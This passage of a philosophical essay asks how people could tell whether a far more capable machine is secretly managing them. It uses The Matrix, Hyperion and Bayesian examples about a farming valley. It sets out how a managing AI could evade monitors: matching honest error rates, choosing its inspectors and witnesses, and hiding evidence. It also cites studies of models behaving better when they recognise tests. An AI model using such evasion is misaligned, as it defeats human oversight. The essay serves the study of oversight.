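Later studies suggest that the answers depend heavily on the story. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that about 84% of 79 students chose reality in Nozick's original scenario. Weijers then wrote a version meant to remove people's preference for the familiar. In it, participants choose between a machine and reality for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in each. About 55% chose the machine for him.

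But Boris had enjoyed himself much more in the machine, so someone who valued reality might still have thought the extra pleasure worth it. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland should have let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

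The philosopher Basil Smith raised a different problem in 2011. Students who left de Brigard's machine would lose everyone they knew, so they might have stayed for their friends and family. Weijers's 2018 figures support him. When he offered 140 people a place in a machine, 42% thought they should accept. When he asked another 101 people to imagine that all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought they should accept.

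Weijers also describes a choice much closer to Cypher's in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013). In the story, a philosopher visits reality and finds it slightly dull. Most of his friends and family are in machines or don't exist, and his real father is a stranger. He can stay, or he can take a pill, go back and forget. Weijers says far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, but this is his impression from presenting both, and he gives no count.

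People's decision to stay is therefore weak evidence that they are well treated. If half the Hegemony kept using the portals after learning what the Core did to travellers' brains, some would have weighed the harm against the convenience and accepted it, while others would have continued out of habit or because they had family on another planet. The experiments also leave out exploitation, which matters most here. De Brigard's Mr. Smith apologises for an accident, and nobody profits from keeping the students plugged in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that *The Matrix* adds another motive, the wish not to be exploited. That wish would presumably lead more people to leave, but none of these studies measured it.

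### When leaving tells an investigator something

Cypher's complaint suggests that the first requirement is knowledge. *Contact with reality*, a LessWrong post, argues that an informed comparison requires knowing what life outside the machine offers. People also need to know what the machine takes from them while they stay.

A machine that supplies this knowledge can falsify it. It could make the outside sound dreadful, or admit to a small use of people to hide a larger one. People who go out and come back would be better witnesses, if the machine doesn't choose who returns or edit their memories. Even then, someone who wakes up in a pod can't be certain that the pod isn't part of another simulation.

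People also need somewhere to go. When Mr. Smith offered prison as the alternative, 87% of the students stayed, but that figure reflects how bad prison is more than what they thought of the machine. A manager could fake this condition with a pleasant refuge that is much too small. A hut over the pass with a stove and a year's flour for ten people might look like an exit for the whole valley, but it could feed only those ten for the year. Zion has the same fault on a larger scale, so an investigator should compare the number of people who want to leave with the number the refuge could feed.

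The machine must also not punish people for leaving. It can fake tolerance by having someone else punish them, as the Core does with the Pax, or by waiting. For most of a century, Zion's survival looked like evidence that the machines couldn't reach it. The machine can also arrange accidents. If it doubled the rate of fatal accidents, the increase might show up in the records of all the Pax's carriers, but among fifty leavers it could mean two deaths in twenty years instead of one, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

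Finally, people must be able to leave without the suspected manager's help. Neo fails this test because he leaves through the machines' drain, and Zion's people fail it whenever they consult the Oracle. The Ousters do best, since they have their own ships, farms and leaders. A manager can fake independence by hiding its part in the escape, for example by secretly owning the rival supplier or writing the prophecy that the rebels live by. An investigator would have to trace who made each step of an escape possible, and might still miss the real sponsor.

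A manager that can fake all of this for a few people who leave would find it much harder to fake for everyone. The machines of the Matrix can spare one captive in a hundred, but when people left in large numbers after the truce, the machines ran short of power. The valley's council could therefore ask all the farmers to take out their earpieces for one calm month, on a date that it picks before it hears the forecast. The machine would lose something only if it was tapping sleeping brains rather than just predicting the weather, and it would then want the earpieces back in. If it announced a week of storms, somebody would have to climb to the pass and look at the sky to find out whether the warning was true.

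## Weighing anomalies, physical evidence and insiders' accounts

Suppose a farmer climbs to the pass during the week the machine forecast storms and finds a clear sky. The forecast was wrong, but honest forecasters make errors too. To decide how suspicious to be, she has to compare how often an honest machine and a dishonest one would get the weather this wrong. Characters in the stories have to make the same comparison when they find a glitch, a corpse or a confession.

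### The cat in *The Matrix*

While Neo is back in the simulation with Morpheus's crew, he sees a black cat walk past, then another that looks just like it. He mentions a little déjà vu, and everyone stops. In the dialogue quoted by the film blog theforekatz (2017), Trinity asks whether it was the same cat, and Neo thinks it might have been. She explains that déjà vu is "usually a glitch in the Matrix" and happens when the machines change something. The crew soon find that the machines have bricked up the building's windows to trap them inside.

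Most people get déjà vu now and then. If Neo had seen the cat a year earlier on his way to work, he would probably have soon forgotten it. Trinity can infer more from it because Zion's crews watch the simulation's code from outside and can presumably compare changes in the code with what people inside notice. She also already knows that the building is simulated, so she only needs to work out whether somebody has just altered it.

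The cat would be much less useful to a captive who wondered whether the whole world was real, because people in a real world also misremember cats. Neo isn't sure what he saw, and the cat is gone by the time anyone asks him about it.

### What one anomaly is worth

Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a number. In an example with invented figures, a member of the valley's council thinks there is a 10% chance that the machine is secretly managing the valley. She decides in advance what will count as an anomaly, such as a storm forecast that fails in a week when the council had planned to survey the road. The probability of an anomaly in any given year is 0.3 if the machine is managing the valley and 0.1 if it isn't.

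Imagine 1,000 valleys like hers. The machine manages 100 of them, and 30 of those see an anomaly this year. Of the other 900, 90 see one by chance. The share of valleys with an anomaly that the machine manages is therefore:

30 / (30 + 90) = 25%

So an anomaly should raise her estimate from 10% to 25%. A quiet year should lower it to 8%, because 70 of the 880 valleys that have quiet years are managed.

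If a managing machine hides its work better and lets an anomaly through with a probability of only 0.05, anomalies occur in five managed valleys and the same 90 unmanaged ones. Seeing one therefore lowers her estimate to about 5%. A careful manager would probably have prevented the failed forecast, so the failure looks more like an honest mistake. A year without an anomaly leaves her estimate at 10.5%, almost where it started.

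| Probability that a managing machine lets an anomaly through | Her estimate after an anomaly | Her estimate after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 10.5% |

Anomalies are evidence of management only if they are more common in managed valleys than in unmanaged ones. A manager that wanted to stay hidden would therefore aim for a rate of 0.1, the rate at which an honest machine fails. The council member could then keep perfect records for a century without learning from them whether the valley is managed.

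In practice she wouldn't know how careful the machine was. Suppose she splits her 10% evenly between a careless manager, with a 0.3 chance of letting an anomaly through each year, and a careful one, with a 0.05 chance. One anomaly then raises her total estimate to 16%. Twenty quiet years in a row, if each year is independent of the others, practically rule out the careless manager but raise her estimate of the careful one from 5% to 14%. An honest machine would go that long without a failure only about one time in eight, so a spotless record is slightly suspicious. She can use this only if she learns the honest failure rate from a source other than the machine. A manager that made the same calculation would also fail on purpose about every ten years, to match the honest rate.

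Researchers who test real AI systems have faced a small version of this problem. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models sometimes recognised a test and took fewer covert actions when they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The parallel is limited because recognising a test is a long way from secretly managing a society, and because the researchers wrote the tests, could change them and could read some of the models' reasoning.

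### A suspicion that nothing could lower

Another member of the council is certain the machine is hiding something. When a storm forecast fails, he concludes that the machine lied. When one comes true, he decides it is building trust for a bigger lie, and when a year passes quietly, he takes this as a sign that it is good at hiding.

His reasoning breaks a rule that follows from Bayes' theorem. Before looking at the evidence, a person's estimate should equal the average of the estimates he might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example with the careless manager, an anomaly turns up in 12% of valleys and leads to 25%, while the other 88% have quiet years that lead to about 8%:

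0.12 × 25% + 0.88 × 8% ≈ 10%

If an anomaly would raise his estimate to 25% and a quiet year would raise it to 12%, he knows today that his estimate will soon be at least 12%, so he has no reason to wait for the year to end before raising it. If he kept reasoning this way, he would become certain without looking at anything, and he would be just as certain in a valley that the machine had left alone.

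He could still be right about the machine. A careful manager would produce a quiet year, so a quiet year doesn't clear the machine, but it isn't evidence against it either. If he believes he faces a careful manager, he should leave his estimate roughly where it was and look for a test that is harder to fake, such as everyone taking out the earpieces at once.

### The invasion and the autopsy

In *The Fall of Hyperion*, the Ousters attack the Hyperion system, and the Hegemony sends its fleets there. Then what look like more Ouster fleets attack the Hegemony's main worlds, which nobody thought the Ousters could do. This anomaly has at least two possible explanations. The Ousters might be much stronger than the Hegemony believed, or the attackers might not be Ousters.

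People had good reason to prefer the first explanation. The Ousters were armed, lived out of sight and had altered their bodies until many looked alien. They were also attacking Hyperion, which made the rest of the accusation easy to believe. The Core could blame its own crimes on an existing enemy instead of having to invent one.

A weapon based on the Core's technology was available to end the war. It would have killed every human on Hyperion and the whole Ouster swarm there. The false invasion was disguised management because it pushed the Hegemony's leaders towards using this weapon while they believed they were defending themselves. An investigator who couldn't examine the attackers could at least have asked who had supplied the weapon and who it would kill.

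The truth begins to come out when the Consul visits the Ouster swarm and its leaders tell him they have attacked only Hyperion. He passes this on to Gladstone. Then Lee, a Hegemony naval officer, transmits a recording of an autopsy on one of the supposed Ousters. The body consumes itself on the table, as happens with cybrids, which are human bodies controlled by the Core's AIs.

The Ousters' denial is almost no evidence on its own, since they would have denied the attack even if guilty. The Consul is also a poor messenger, because he has already betrayed the Hegemony by setting off an Ouster device on Hyperion. The autopsy is much better evidence. Suppose such a corpse is fifty times as likely to turn up if the Core sent the fleet as if the Ousters did. Someone who had put the chance of the Core's guilt at 10% should then raise it to about 85%.

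Anyone who disagreed would have to dispute the fifty. The Ousters would gain from a quarrel between the Hegemony and the Core, and they know how to redesign bodies, so they might have built a corpse to frame the Core. But they would have had to copy one of the Core's techniques and count on a Hegemony ship to recover the right body and cut it open. The recording presumably also travelled by fatline, which the Core ran and could have cut off. It is more believable because it got through despite harming the Core.

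The corpse's self-destruction was presumably meant to hide where it came from, but it revealed the origin because the Hegemony knew of only one maker whose bodies behaved that way. A corpse with an Ouster's wings and genes might have fooled Lee. Still, the self-destruction left him with only a recording, so nobody else could examine that body. A careful navy would have repeated the autopsy on another ship.

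### Evidence that people plant

In *Hyperion*, the priest and archaeologist Paul Duré forged physical evidence on a colony world, faking finds to suggest that Christianity had arrived there before humans did. He hoped to revive the Church, but it exiled him to Hyperion after others discovered the fraud. There he met the Bikura, a small group who all carried the cruciform, and described them in his journal.

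Nobody should have believed this journal on its own, because Duré had already faked one miracle for the Church and was now reporting a second. When Lenar Hoyt went to look for him, he found him fixed to a tesla tree, a plant that gathers electricity and releases it as lightning. Duré had crucified himself there to try to destroy his own cross. For seven years the lightning had killed him again and again, and the cross had revived him each time. Hoyt could see for himself what the cross did, so Duré's reputation no longer mattered.

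A planted clue can also point to somebody else. If the farmers found a magnet inside the rain gauge on the pass, they might blame the pedlar who had sold them magnets in the spring. That would help the machine, because they would then throw out the pedlar and keep the earpieces. So the council should ask who could have arranged for them to find the magnet, as well as whom it points to.

The machines of *The Matrix* direct suspicion onto innocent people without planting evidence. Smith and the other Agents can take over the body of anyone still connected to the simulation, so the rebels have to treat every passer-by as a possible attacker. In a speech quoted on the fan wiki Tropedia, Morpheus tells Neo that many captives are so "hopelessly dependent on the system" that they would fight to protect it. He may be right, but the rebels end up shooting people they came to free, which would give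 the captives good reason to see them as the enemy.

### Four insiders

An insider can quickly explain what an investigator might never discover. Johnny and Ummon explain the Core this way, and Morpheus and the Architect explain the Matrix.

| Insider | What he is in a position to know | What he wants | What he gets wrong or can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny | The Core, but with part of his memory missing | To find out who attacked him, and to live as a human | Why the Core made him |
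| Ummon | The Core's history, factions and plans | Unclear, since he kills Johnny and lets Lamia go | Which parts of his account serve his own side |
| Morpheus | The pods he has seen, and a history that others told him | To free people and find the One | The prophecy, and probably the power plant |
| The Architect | The design of the Matrix | To send Neo to the Source | What Neo will do for Trinity, and whether he can save her |

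Johnny is a cybrid whose personality the Core modelled on the poet John Keats. He hires Brawne Lamia, a private detective, to investigate his own murder, which erased some of his memory. They fall in love and use virtual reality to break into the Core, where they learn that its AIs disagree about the project to build a god. Johnny's body then dies in an ambush, but his mind survives in an implant in Lamia's skull.

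Johnny is probably sincere, since he dies for his story, but he has lost memories and doesn't know what his makers built into him. The break-in is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Core controls the virtual reality that he and Lamia broke into. A faction that wanted them to find a particular secret could have left it where they would look.

Ummon knows far more. In *The Fall of Hyperion*, he tells Lamia and Johnny, largely in riddles, about the Core's motives and the war between the two future gods. His admission that the Core enslaved people harms the Core, and people seldom invent confessions that harm their own side. But Ummon may not think of the Core as one side. An AI that wanted to ruin a rival faction could tell humans the truth about that faction and keep quiet about its own. Ummon destroys Johnny at the end of the conversation but releases Lamia, so he presumably either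 wanted humans to hear his account or didn't care whether they did.

Gladstone gets her most important information from an odder source, a second Keats personality who goes by the name Joseph Severn. He dreams about the pilgrims on Hyperion and reports his dreams to her. Later he tells her in a dream that the Core lives inside the portal network. It would have been reckless to destroy the network just because something the Core had built told her to in her sleep. But Severn's earlier dreams had described events that other people could confirm, and the Consul's report and the autopsy had already given her reason to suspect the Core before she learned from the dream where to attack it.

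Morpheus has no reason to deceive Neo, but his claims still need to be weighed separately because they come from different sources. He saw the pods himself. Other people told him about the war, the Oracle told him about the One, and nobody knows where he got the figure for body heat. He is equally confident about all of them, so his confidence doesn't show which are true.

His crew's agreement, including Switch's jokes about batteries, adds little, because they presumably learned the story from him or from the same people in Zion. If a witness is three times as likely to blame the machine when it is guilty as when it is innocent, one such witness raises a 10% suspicion to 25%, and a second, independent one raises it to 50%. If the second witness is only repeating what the first told her, the suspicion stays at 25%.

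Of the four, the Architect is the best placed to know the truth and has the clearest reason to mislead, since he wants Neo to choose a particular door. Everything he tells Neo about Zion and the earlier Ones makes resistance look pointless. Neo can't check whether there were really five predecessors, but he can almost immediately check the Architect's prediction that Trinity is about to die and that he can't prevent it. Neo goes to her, and when a bullet stops her heart, he restarts it. She dies in the next film, but not in the way the Architect predicted.

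The rest of the Architect's account may still be true despite this failure. He designed the Matrix, so he is probably right about how it works, and Agent Smith also says that the first version failed. But Smith is another of the machines' programs and may have got the story from the same source. The Architect is a poor authority on what humans will do, since by his own account he needed another program to work out why people kept rejecting his simulations.

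### When the revelation changes

The Hegemony's survivors learned that the Core had attacked them, saw the portals destroyed and wrongly believed that the Core was dead. No one had seen it die. People inferred its death from its silence, but a surviving Core had good reason to keep quiet while it found a new way to use them.

In his 1997 interview with Locus, Simmons admitted that, as a reader, he is sometimes irritated when a writer continues a story and reveals that something told with seeming candour was untrue. He thought this could be a dirty trick, but he had done it himself in *The Fall of Hyperion*, which showed that some things in *Hyperion* "were not as first perceived".

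He also gave the characters a reason to doubt the earlier books, whose story exists in the last two novels as a long poem by Martin Silenus. Silenus was on Hyperion for part of the story and learned the rest from others. Raul Endymion grows up knowing the poem and discovers that parts of it are wrong. Anyone who used the poem to investigate the Core would repeat Silenus's mistakes, including the belief that the Core had gone.

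The *Matrix* films revise themselves too, and fans disagree about whether the Wachowskis planned it. James McTeigue, an assistant director on the trilogy, said the makers had envisaged the films from the start as "a complete cycle". Textual Variations' *A Deleted 'Matrix' Subplot Directly Contradicts Its Sequels* argues that most of the sequels' story was a later revision. If that is right, Morpheus's prophecy may have been true when the first film came out, and the Wachowskis made it false four years later.

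For a reader, the truth about these worlds is whatever the latest instalment has established. A person living in one of them doesn't face an author's revisions, but an explanation that fits everything known so far can still fail at the next discovery. Some parts of an explanation are safer than others. The finding that Lee's corpse was a cybrid held up through two more novels, because somebody had cut the body open and recorded what happened. The conclusion that the Core had died was later overturned, because it rested only on the absence of any sign of life.

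### The crew of the *Eriophora*

In Peter Watts's *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* (2018), the investigators are hardly ever awake, and their suspect, an AI they call the Chimp, decides when to wake them. Their starship, the *Eriophora*, is a converted asteroid that has travelled for about 66 million years, building wormhole gates for a humanity that may no longer exist. The crew sleep in suspended animation, and the Chimp wakes a few of them when it needs help with a gate.

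Letson (2018), in *Russell Letson reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts*, puts the crew at 30,000 and the launch in the 23rd century. Di Filippo (2018), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts*, puts the crew at several thousand and the launch in the 22nd century. Other reviewers also give 30,000, so that figure is probably right, unless they all took it from the same press release.

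The designers made the Chimp slightly less intelligent than an average human so that it wouldn't get creative with the mission or go mad from boredom. It therefore needs a crew. According to tzerisle's *The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* (2018), a crew member, Lian, hopes to disrupt the algorithms that govern the Chimp's confidence so that it will depend on people even more.

The crew know what the Chimp gains from humans, because it wakes them up to work. It hides how it treats them while they sleep. Tachyon Publications, which published the novel, advertises the Chimp as an enemy that "honestly, only wants what's best for you". The crew come to doubt this. Sunday Ahzmundin, the narrator, finds a hidden chamber while looking for a missing crewmate. According to Call to Reason's *The Freeze-Frame Revolution*, the crew begin to suspect that the Chimp has been killing people in their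 sleep once they stop being useful.

They could easily have missed it. The novel's opening page, which StoryBundle's *The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* reprints, mentions more than 100,000 gates, and only 300 of the first 5,000 (6%) needed anyone awake. If the same proportion held for the whole voyage and each of those gates took five people, there would have been about 30,000 shifts to fill in 66 million years, an average of one per crew member. A living sleeper could miss every shift without anyone finding it odd, and would look the same on the roster as a dead one.

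The Chimp also chooses its witnesses, because it controls who is woken. It wakes Sunday more often than most because she gets on well with the others, and she begins the story as its ally. If it mostly woke people who liked it, they could truthfully report that everyone they met was content. An investigator on the *Eriophora* would need to interview people the Chimp did not want to wake.

Once Sunday joins the mutiny, the crew have to hide from the Chimp, the machine that manages them and can see through their eyes. They look for places it can't watch, and they use the careful manager's method against it. Letson describes how they disguise messages as graffiti, games, music and jokes. Bored people make these things anyway, so another scribble on a wall is hardly more likely during a mutiny than before one.

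The Chimp keeps up with them better than such a limited machine should. By the end, Sunday is convinced that it has a secret ally who understands human psychology. In another of Watts's stories, she seems certain that the mission planners arranged this in case of mutiny. Call to Reason complains that Watts lets his characters theorise without ever confirming that they are right. Nobody can ask the planners, who have been dead for more than 60 million years. Sunday has to decide which of her friends to trust without knowing whether the ally exists.

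## Telling non-interference from power held in reserve

Suppose the farming valley has done everything an investigator could ask. The council has compared forty years of storm forecasts with the weather and found only mistakes that looked honest. Engineers have taken earpieces apart and found no tap. Everyone went without earpieces for a month, and the machine did not object. Some families have moved over the pass and are doing well there.

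People would expect these results from a machine that leaves them alone, but also from one that will never allow a road over the pass, if nobody in the valley has wanted one yet. That second machine has had no reason to slant its forecasts, so the council would find no slanted ones.

### The watcher who does nothing

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, describes a man who holds power in reserve. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if Jones is going to choose something else. He would then change Jones's mind with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones has his own reasons for doing what Black wants, so Black never has to act.

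Frankfurt was writing about blame. Most philosophers accepted that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. That rule would excuse Jones, because Black would have stopped him from doing anything else. Frankfurt thought it would be unreasonable to excuse Jones, since Black had nothing to do with what Jones did. He proposed a narrower rule, under which a person is not responsible if he acted only because he could not have done otherwise.

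Philosophers still dispute the example. Uzquiano reports in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* that some philosophers object that Jones keeps a "flicker" of an alternative, because he could at least have begun to decide differently and so prompted Black to intervene. Frankfurt answers that such a flicker is too slight to matter morally. Alvarez argues in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’* that the examples are incoherent, because nothing could cause a person to perform an action that he can't avoid performing.

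We can apply Frankfurt's example of Black to the valley without deciding who deserves blame. Frankfurt says that "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence", so a complete record of Jones's life would look the same whether or not Black was there. Such a record is equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the estimate of the council member who uses Bayes' rule to judge her risk. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine could take Black's place.

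The flicker is more useful to an investigator than to a moral philosopher. Black has to know what Jones is about to decide, so Frankfurt imagines that Jones's face always twitches before he picks one of the options, and Black watches for the twitch. Likewise, a machine that would step in if someone suggested a road has to listen for the suggestion, and the council could look for signs that it is listening. But if the earpieces have microphones so that farmers can ask about the weather, finding one wouldn't show that the machine is listening for talk of roads.

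The council could also try to provoke the machine. If the machine would block one possible project in a thousand, and the council pursued fifty chosen at random, the council would have a 5% chance of hitting the forbidden one. Guessing what the machine cares about could improve those odds. But a machine that judged people as well as Black does might recognise a trial project and let it pass. The farmers would probably have to actually want a road and start digging to learn what the machine would do about it.

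### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks Black's presence matters a great deal even if Black never acts. He takes his view of freedom from the Roman republic, where a free person was someone without a master. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes a Roman image of a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. The slave may spend every day as he likes, but only with his master's permission. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) treats the slave as unfree however much latitude the master gives him.

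Pettit's word for the slave's condition is domination. By his 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A tax that citizens can contest and repeal needn't dominate them, even though they have to pay it. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit as saying that freedom requires open doors and also "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without consequence.

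Isaiah Berlin held a simpler, rival view, defining political freedom as "not being interfered with by others" (quoted in Isocracy). On this definition, a slave whose master never interferes seems to be free, which Pettit takes as a sign that the definition is flawed.

Later defenders of Berlin's approach, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, have a better answer than calling the slave free. They count a person as unfree to do whatever others would prevent her from doing if she tried. Most masters, however kind, would not tolerate everything. The slave may be able to take the afternoon off or insult his master, but he probably can't do both. So he has already lost some freedom, and how much depends on how likely his master is to step in.

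On this view, a slave has lost no freedom if the master would never step in, whatever the slave did. Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone in a nearby community. The giant could easily rule them, but he hates the idea and goes to live in a cave in the hills. Kramer doesn't think the giant makes them any less free.

Pettit's answer, as IEET's *Freedom* explains it, starts with a prisoner who trains himself to want only what the warden allows. He will never feel frustrated, but it would be absurd to say that he has freed himself. Berlin agreed, and so rejected the idea that freedom means getting what one wants. Pettit then considers a prisoner who flatters the warden into leaving the doors unlocked. The flattery makes interference unlikely, so it would free him if only the likelihood of interference mattered, a conclusion Pettit finds just as absurd.

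Carter and Kramer can reply that the flatterer isn't free on their account either, because he can't both keep the doors open and tell the warden what he thinks of him. That seems right, so the real disagreement is about the giant. Pettit thinks the neighbours live as they please only because the giant allows it, while Kramer thinks they don't depend on his permission in any way that leaves them worse off, because he would forbid nothing.

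Pettit's standard can look impossibly strict. Any three strong farmers could overpower a fourth, so if that ability were enough for domination, everyone in the valley would be dominated. Pettit can answer that the three would face a court afterwards and so couldn't do it with impunity. More broadly, Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 criticism Pettit discusses, questions how much weight non-domination should have in deciding what the law and the state ought to do.

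### Three machines with the same record

The dispute matters to the valley because three quite different machines could have produced the same forty quiet years.

| The machine | What it has done to the farmers | Are they free, for Carter and Kramer? | Are they free, for Pettit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only forecast, and the farmers check it with their own instruments | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Could block any plan, but never would | Nothing | Yes | No |
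| Would block a road, but nobody has wanted one | Nothing | Not to build a road | No |

To apply Carter and Kramer's view, the council has to know what a powerful machine would do if the farmers wanted a road. Pettit's view only requires knowing what the machine could do, which engineers have a much better chance of finding out. If an earpiece can put its wearer to sleep on command, a follower of Pettit can say today that the machine dominates the wearer, without guessing at its motives. A neighbour may object that what matters is what the machine would do, and that Pettit's follower asks what it could do only because she can't find that out.

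The portals raise the same issue. Even an honest Core that tapped nobody's brain could strand billions of people by closing them. Pettit would consider the Hegemony unfree because it would be at the Core's mercy. His critics would say the Hegemony's freedom depends on whether anything it did could lead the Core to close the portals. A century of reliable travel wouldn't establish whether the Hegemony was free on either view.

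In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's view to real proposals for a friendly superintelligence, an AI that is far cleverer than people and wishes them well. He starts with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets", and replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that even if the AI consulted people before acting, they would still need the power to stop it, just as citizens ultimately need to be able to overthrow their government. He also expects people to pander to such an AI, as cats and dogs work to please the people who feed them. If he is right, people would change their behaviour without any steering from the AI.

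In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's argument proves too much. Many philosophers conceive of God as able to interfere in anyone's choices and impossible to overthrow. By Sparrow's reasoning, anyone who values freedom should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, so anyone who hopes that he does has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also points out that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the kind of republic he describes.

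The comparison seriously challenges Sparrow's argument, since many people hope for a God and don't feel that this betrays their love of freedom. It helps the council less, because the God in Luck's argument is good by definition, whereas the farmers would have to judge whether their machine is good from its record alone.

### A zoo that nobody can detect

A farmer hearing this might decide that the suspicion is empty, because no forecast or earpiece could refute it. Astronomers have discussed a similar suspicion for half a century. The radio astronomer John Ball wondered why humans had never met another civilisation if the galaxy might be full of them. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), he suggested that the others have set the Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. In a perfect zoo, according to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis*, the animals "do not interact with,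 and are unaware of, their zookeepers". Ball acknowledged that his hypothesis predicts that "we shall never find them", because they prefer to stay hidden and have the technology to do so (quoted in Nielsen's *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015).

Finding nothing can't count against a hypothesis that predicts nobody will find anything. Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, listed ten possible answers to the question of where everybody is. He considered discreet watchers a scientific hypothesis, but not civilisations that dabble in human affairs or use humanity as a laboratory experiment, because if someone is dabbling, scientists can't trust their own observations. The captives of the Matrix are in that situation. Ball added that calling a hypothesis unscientific is "very different from saying that it's wrong".

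Some versions of the zoo hypothesis can be tested by observation. Cambias points out in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (2024) that the keepers would have to stop every expanding civilisation from entering the region around the Sun. That would take a huge interstellar civilisation, and in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024), he argues that it couldn't hide, because it would give off heat, radio waves and laser light. If telescopes find none of these, that is evidence against keepers who run on ordinary physics. A believer could save the hypothesis by replying that the keepers hide their heat as well, but telescope observations could then no longer test it.

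The council can divide its suspicions in the same way. If someone claims that the machine has buried explosives under the pass, people can dig there and check. If he then says that the machine would find some other way to stop a road, digging can't test that. The claim may be true, but until he gives a reason to believe it, the council has no more reason to act on it than on Ball's zookeepers. The farmers are better placed than the astronomers, because they know their machine exists and can measure some of what it can do.

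Ball also reasoned that if someone could easily destroy humanity and hasn't, either humans are worth more to him alive or they aren't much of a nuisance. In a version of his paper revised in 2004, he asked how humans could get in anyone's way when they couldn't yet leave their own solar system. The machine's forty years of restraint may likewise show only that the farmers have never been in its way. Ball added that anyone who hides from humans must care about them, or there would be no point in hiding. If the council caught its machine concealing an ability, the council could draw the same conclusion, but it still wouldn't know what the machine cared about.

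### What could turn a guess into a guarantee

From everything described so far, the council can only guess at the machine's character, and a guarantee would have to hold even if that character changed. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that people can give power to unelected institutions without being dominated by them only as long as they can still monitor, contest and override what those institutions do. People could try to keep the same powers over a machine.

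The valley could start by keeping its own weather station, a few trained forecasters and a year's supply of grain. If it could bring in a harvest without the machine's forecasts, the machine couldn't starve it by withholding them. Any other means of pressure would remain, as when the Core couldn't cut off the Ousters' supplies and had them attacked instead. A much cleverer machine might not need force, because it could make its forecasts so good that young people saw no point in learning to read a barometer, and the station would close within a generation. Until then, the grain would give the farmers a year to notice trouble and respond.

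Inspectors could look for hidden equipment, provided the machine didn't choose them or what they examined. Suppose 5% of the valley's 3,000 earpieces contain a device for putting people to sleep. If the inspectors opened sixty at random, they would have a little under a 5% chance (0.95^60) of missing every device. If the machine picked the sixty, it could pick only earpieces without the device, so finding none would not be evidence that the rest were safe. The inspectors would also need instruments and training that didn't come from the machine.

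Still, a power the machine holds in reserve may not be inside the earpiece yet. The machine could add it in the next update, or build it from individually innocent parts, combined in a way no human would think of. A clean inspection therefore rules out only the tricks the inspectors understand, on the day they look. They would have to keep looking, and the machine could learn the inspectors' methods.

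Another machine might recognise a breach that human inspectors couldn't. Suppose people in the next valley use a forecaster whose maker would gain customers by catching its competitor in a lie. If ten independent rivals each had a one-in-ten chance of exposing a breach, at least one of them would do so about 65% of the time. If all ten ran the same program, they might all miss the same breach, and the chance could fall to 10%.

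Rivals can also decide that they would do better by sharing the farmers than by competing for them. In the Hyperion novels, the Core's factions disagreed bitterly about what to do with humans, yet the Core used travellers' brains for centuries before Ummon told any human about it. A rival may also lie to get its competitor thrown out. Even so, inspectors would learn from the accusation where to look, and they could check it without trusting the accuser.

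If someone did catch the machine interfering, the farmers would need a way to punish it. Suppose that interfering would gain the machine 500 coins and that the farmers could make it lose 5,000 by shutting it off. A machine that cared only about coins would then leave them alone as long as it thought the chance of punishment was above 10%. A superior machine could lower that chance by hiding the evidence, or by making the punishment too harmful to the farmers for them to carry it out. Gladstone could destroy the Core's home only by wrecking the Hegemony, and the Core may have assumed that no leader would dare. But if the valley had a year's grain in store, it could get by without the machine, so the threat to switch it off would be easier to believe.

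Zion had no such penalty to enforce its truce with the machines. Once Neo had defeated Smith for them, the city couldn't hold them to the bargain, and some attacked when they ran short of power.

These precautions together might come close to a guarantee if the machine were only somewhat cleverer than the farmers. They weaken as the gap grows, because each depends on people noticing or doing something that the machine can't prevent. When a government office dominates people, the usual remedy is to reform it, for example by limiting its mandate or replacing its officials. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, there is nothing to reform in this way when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. Humans would have to keep the practical power to override an agent that is, by assumption, more capable than they are. Sparrow doubts that they could, and concludes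 that fear of building such an AI is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to one.

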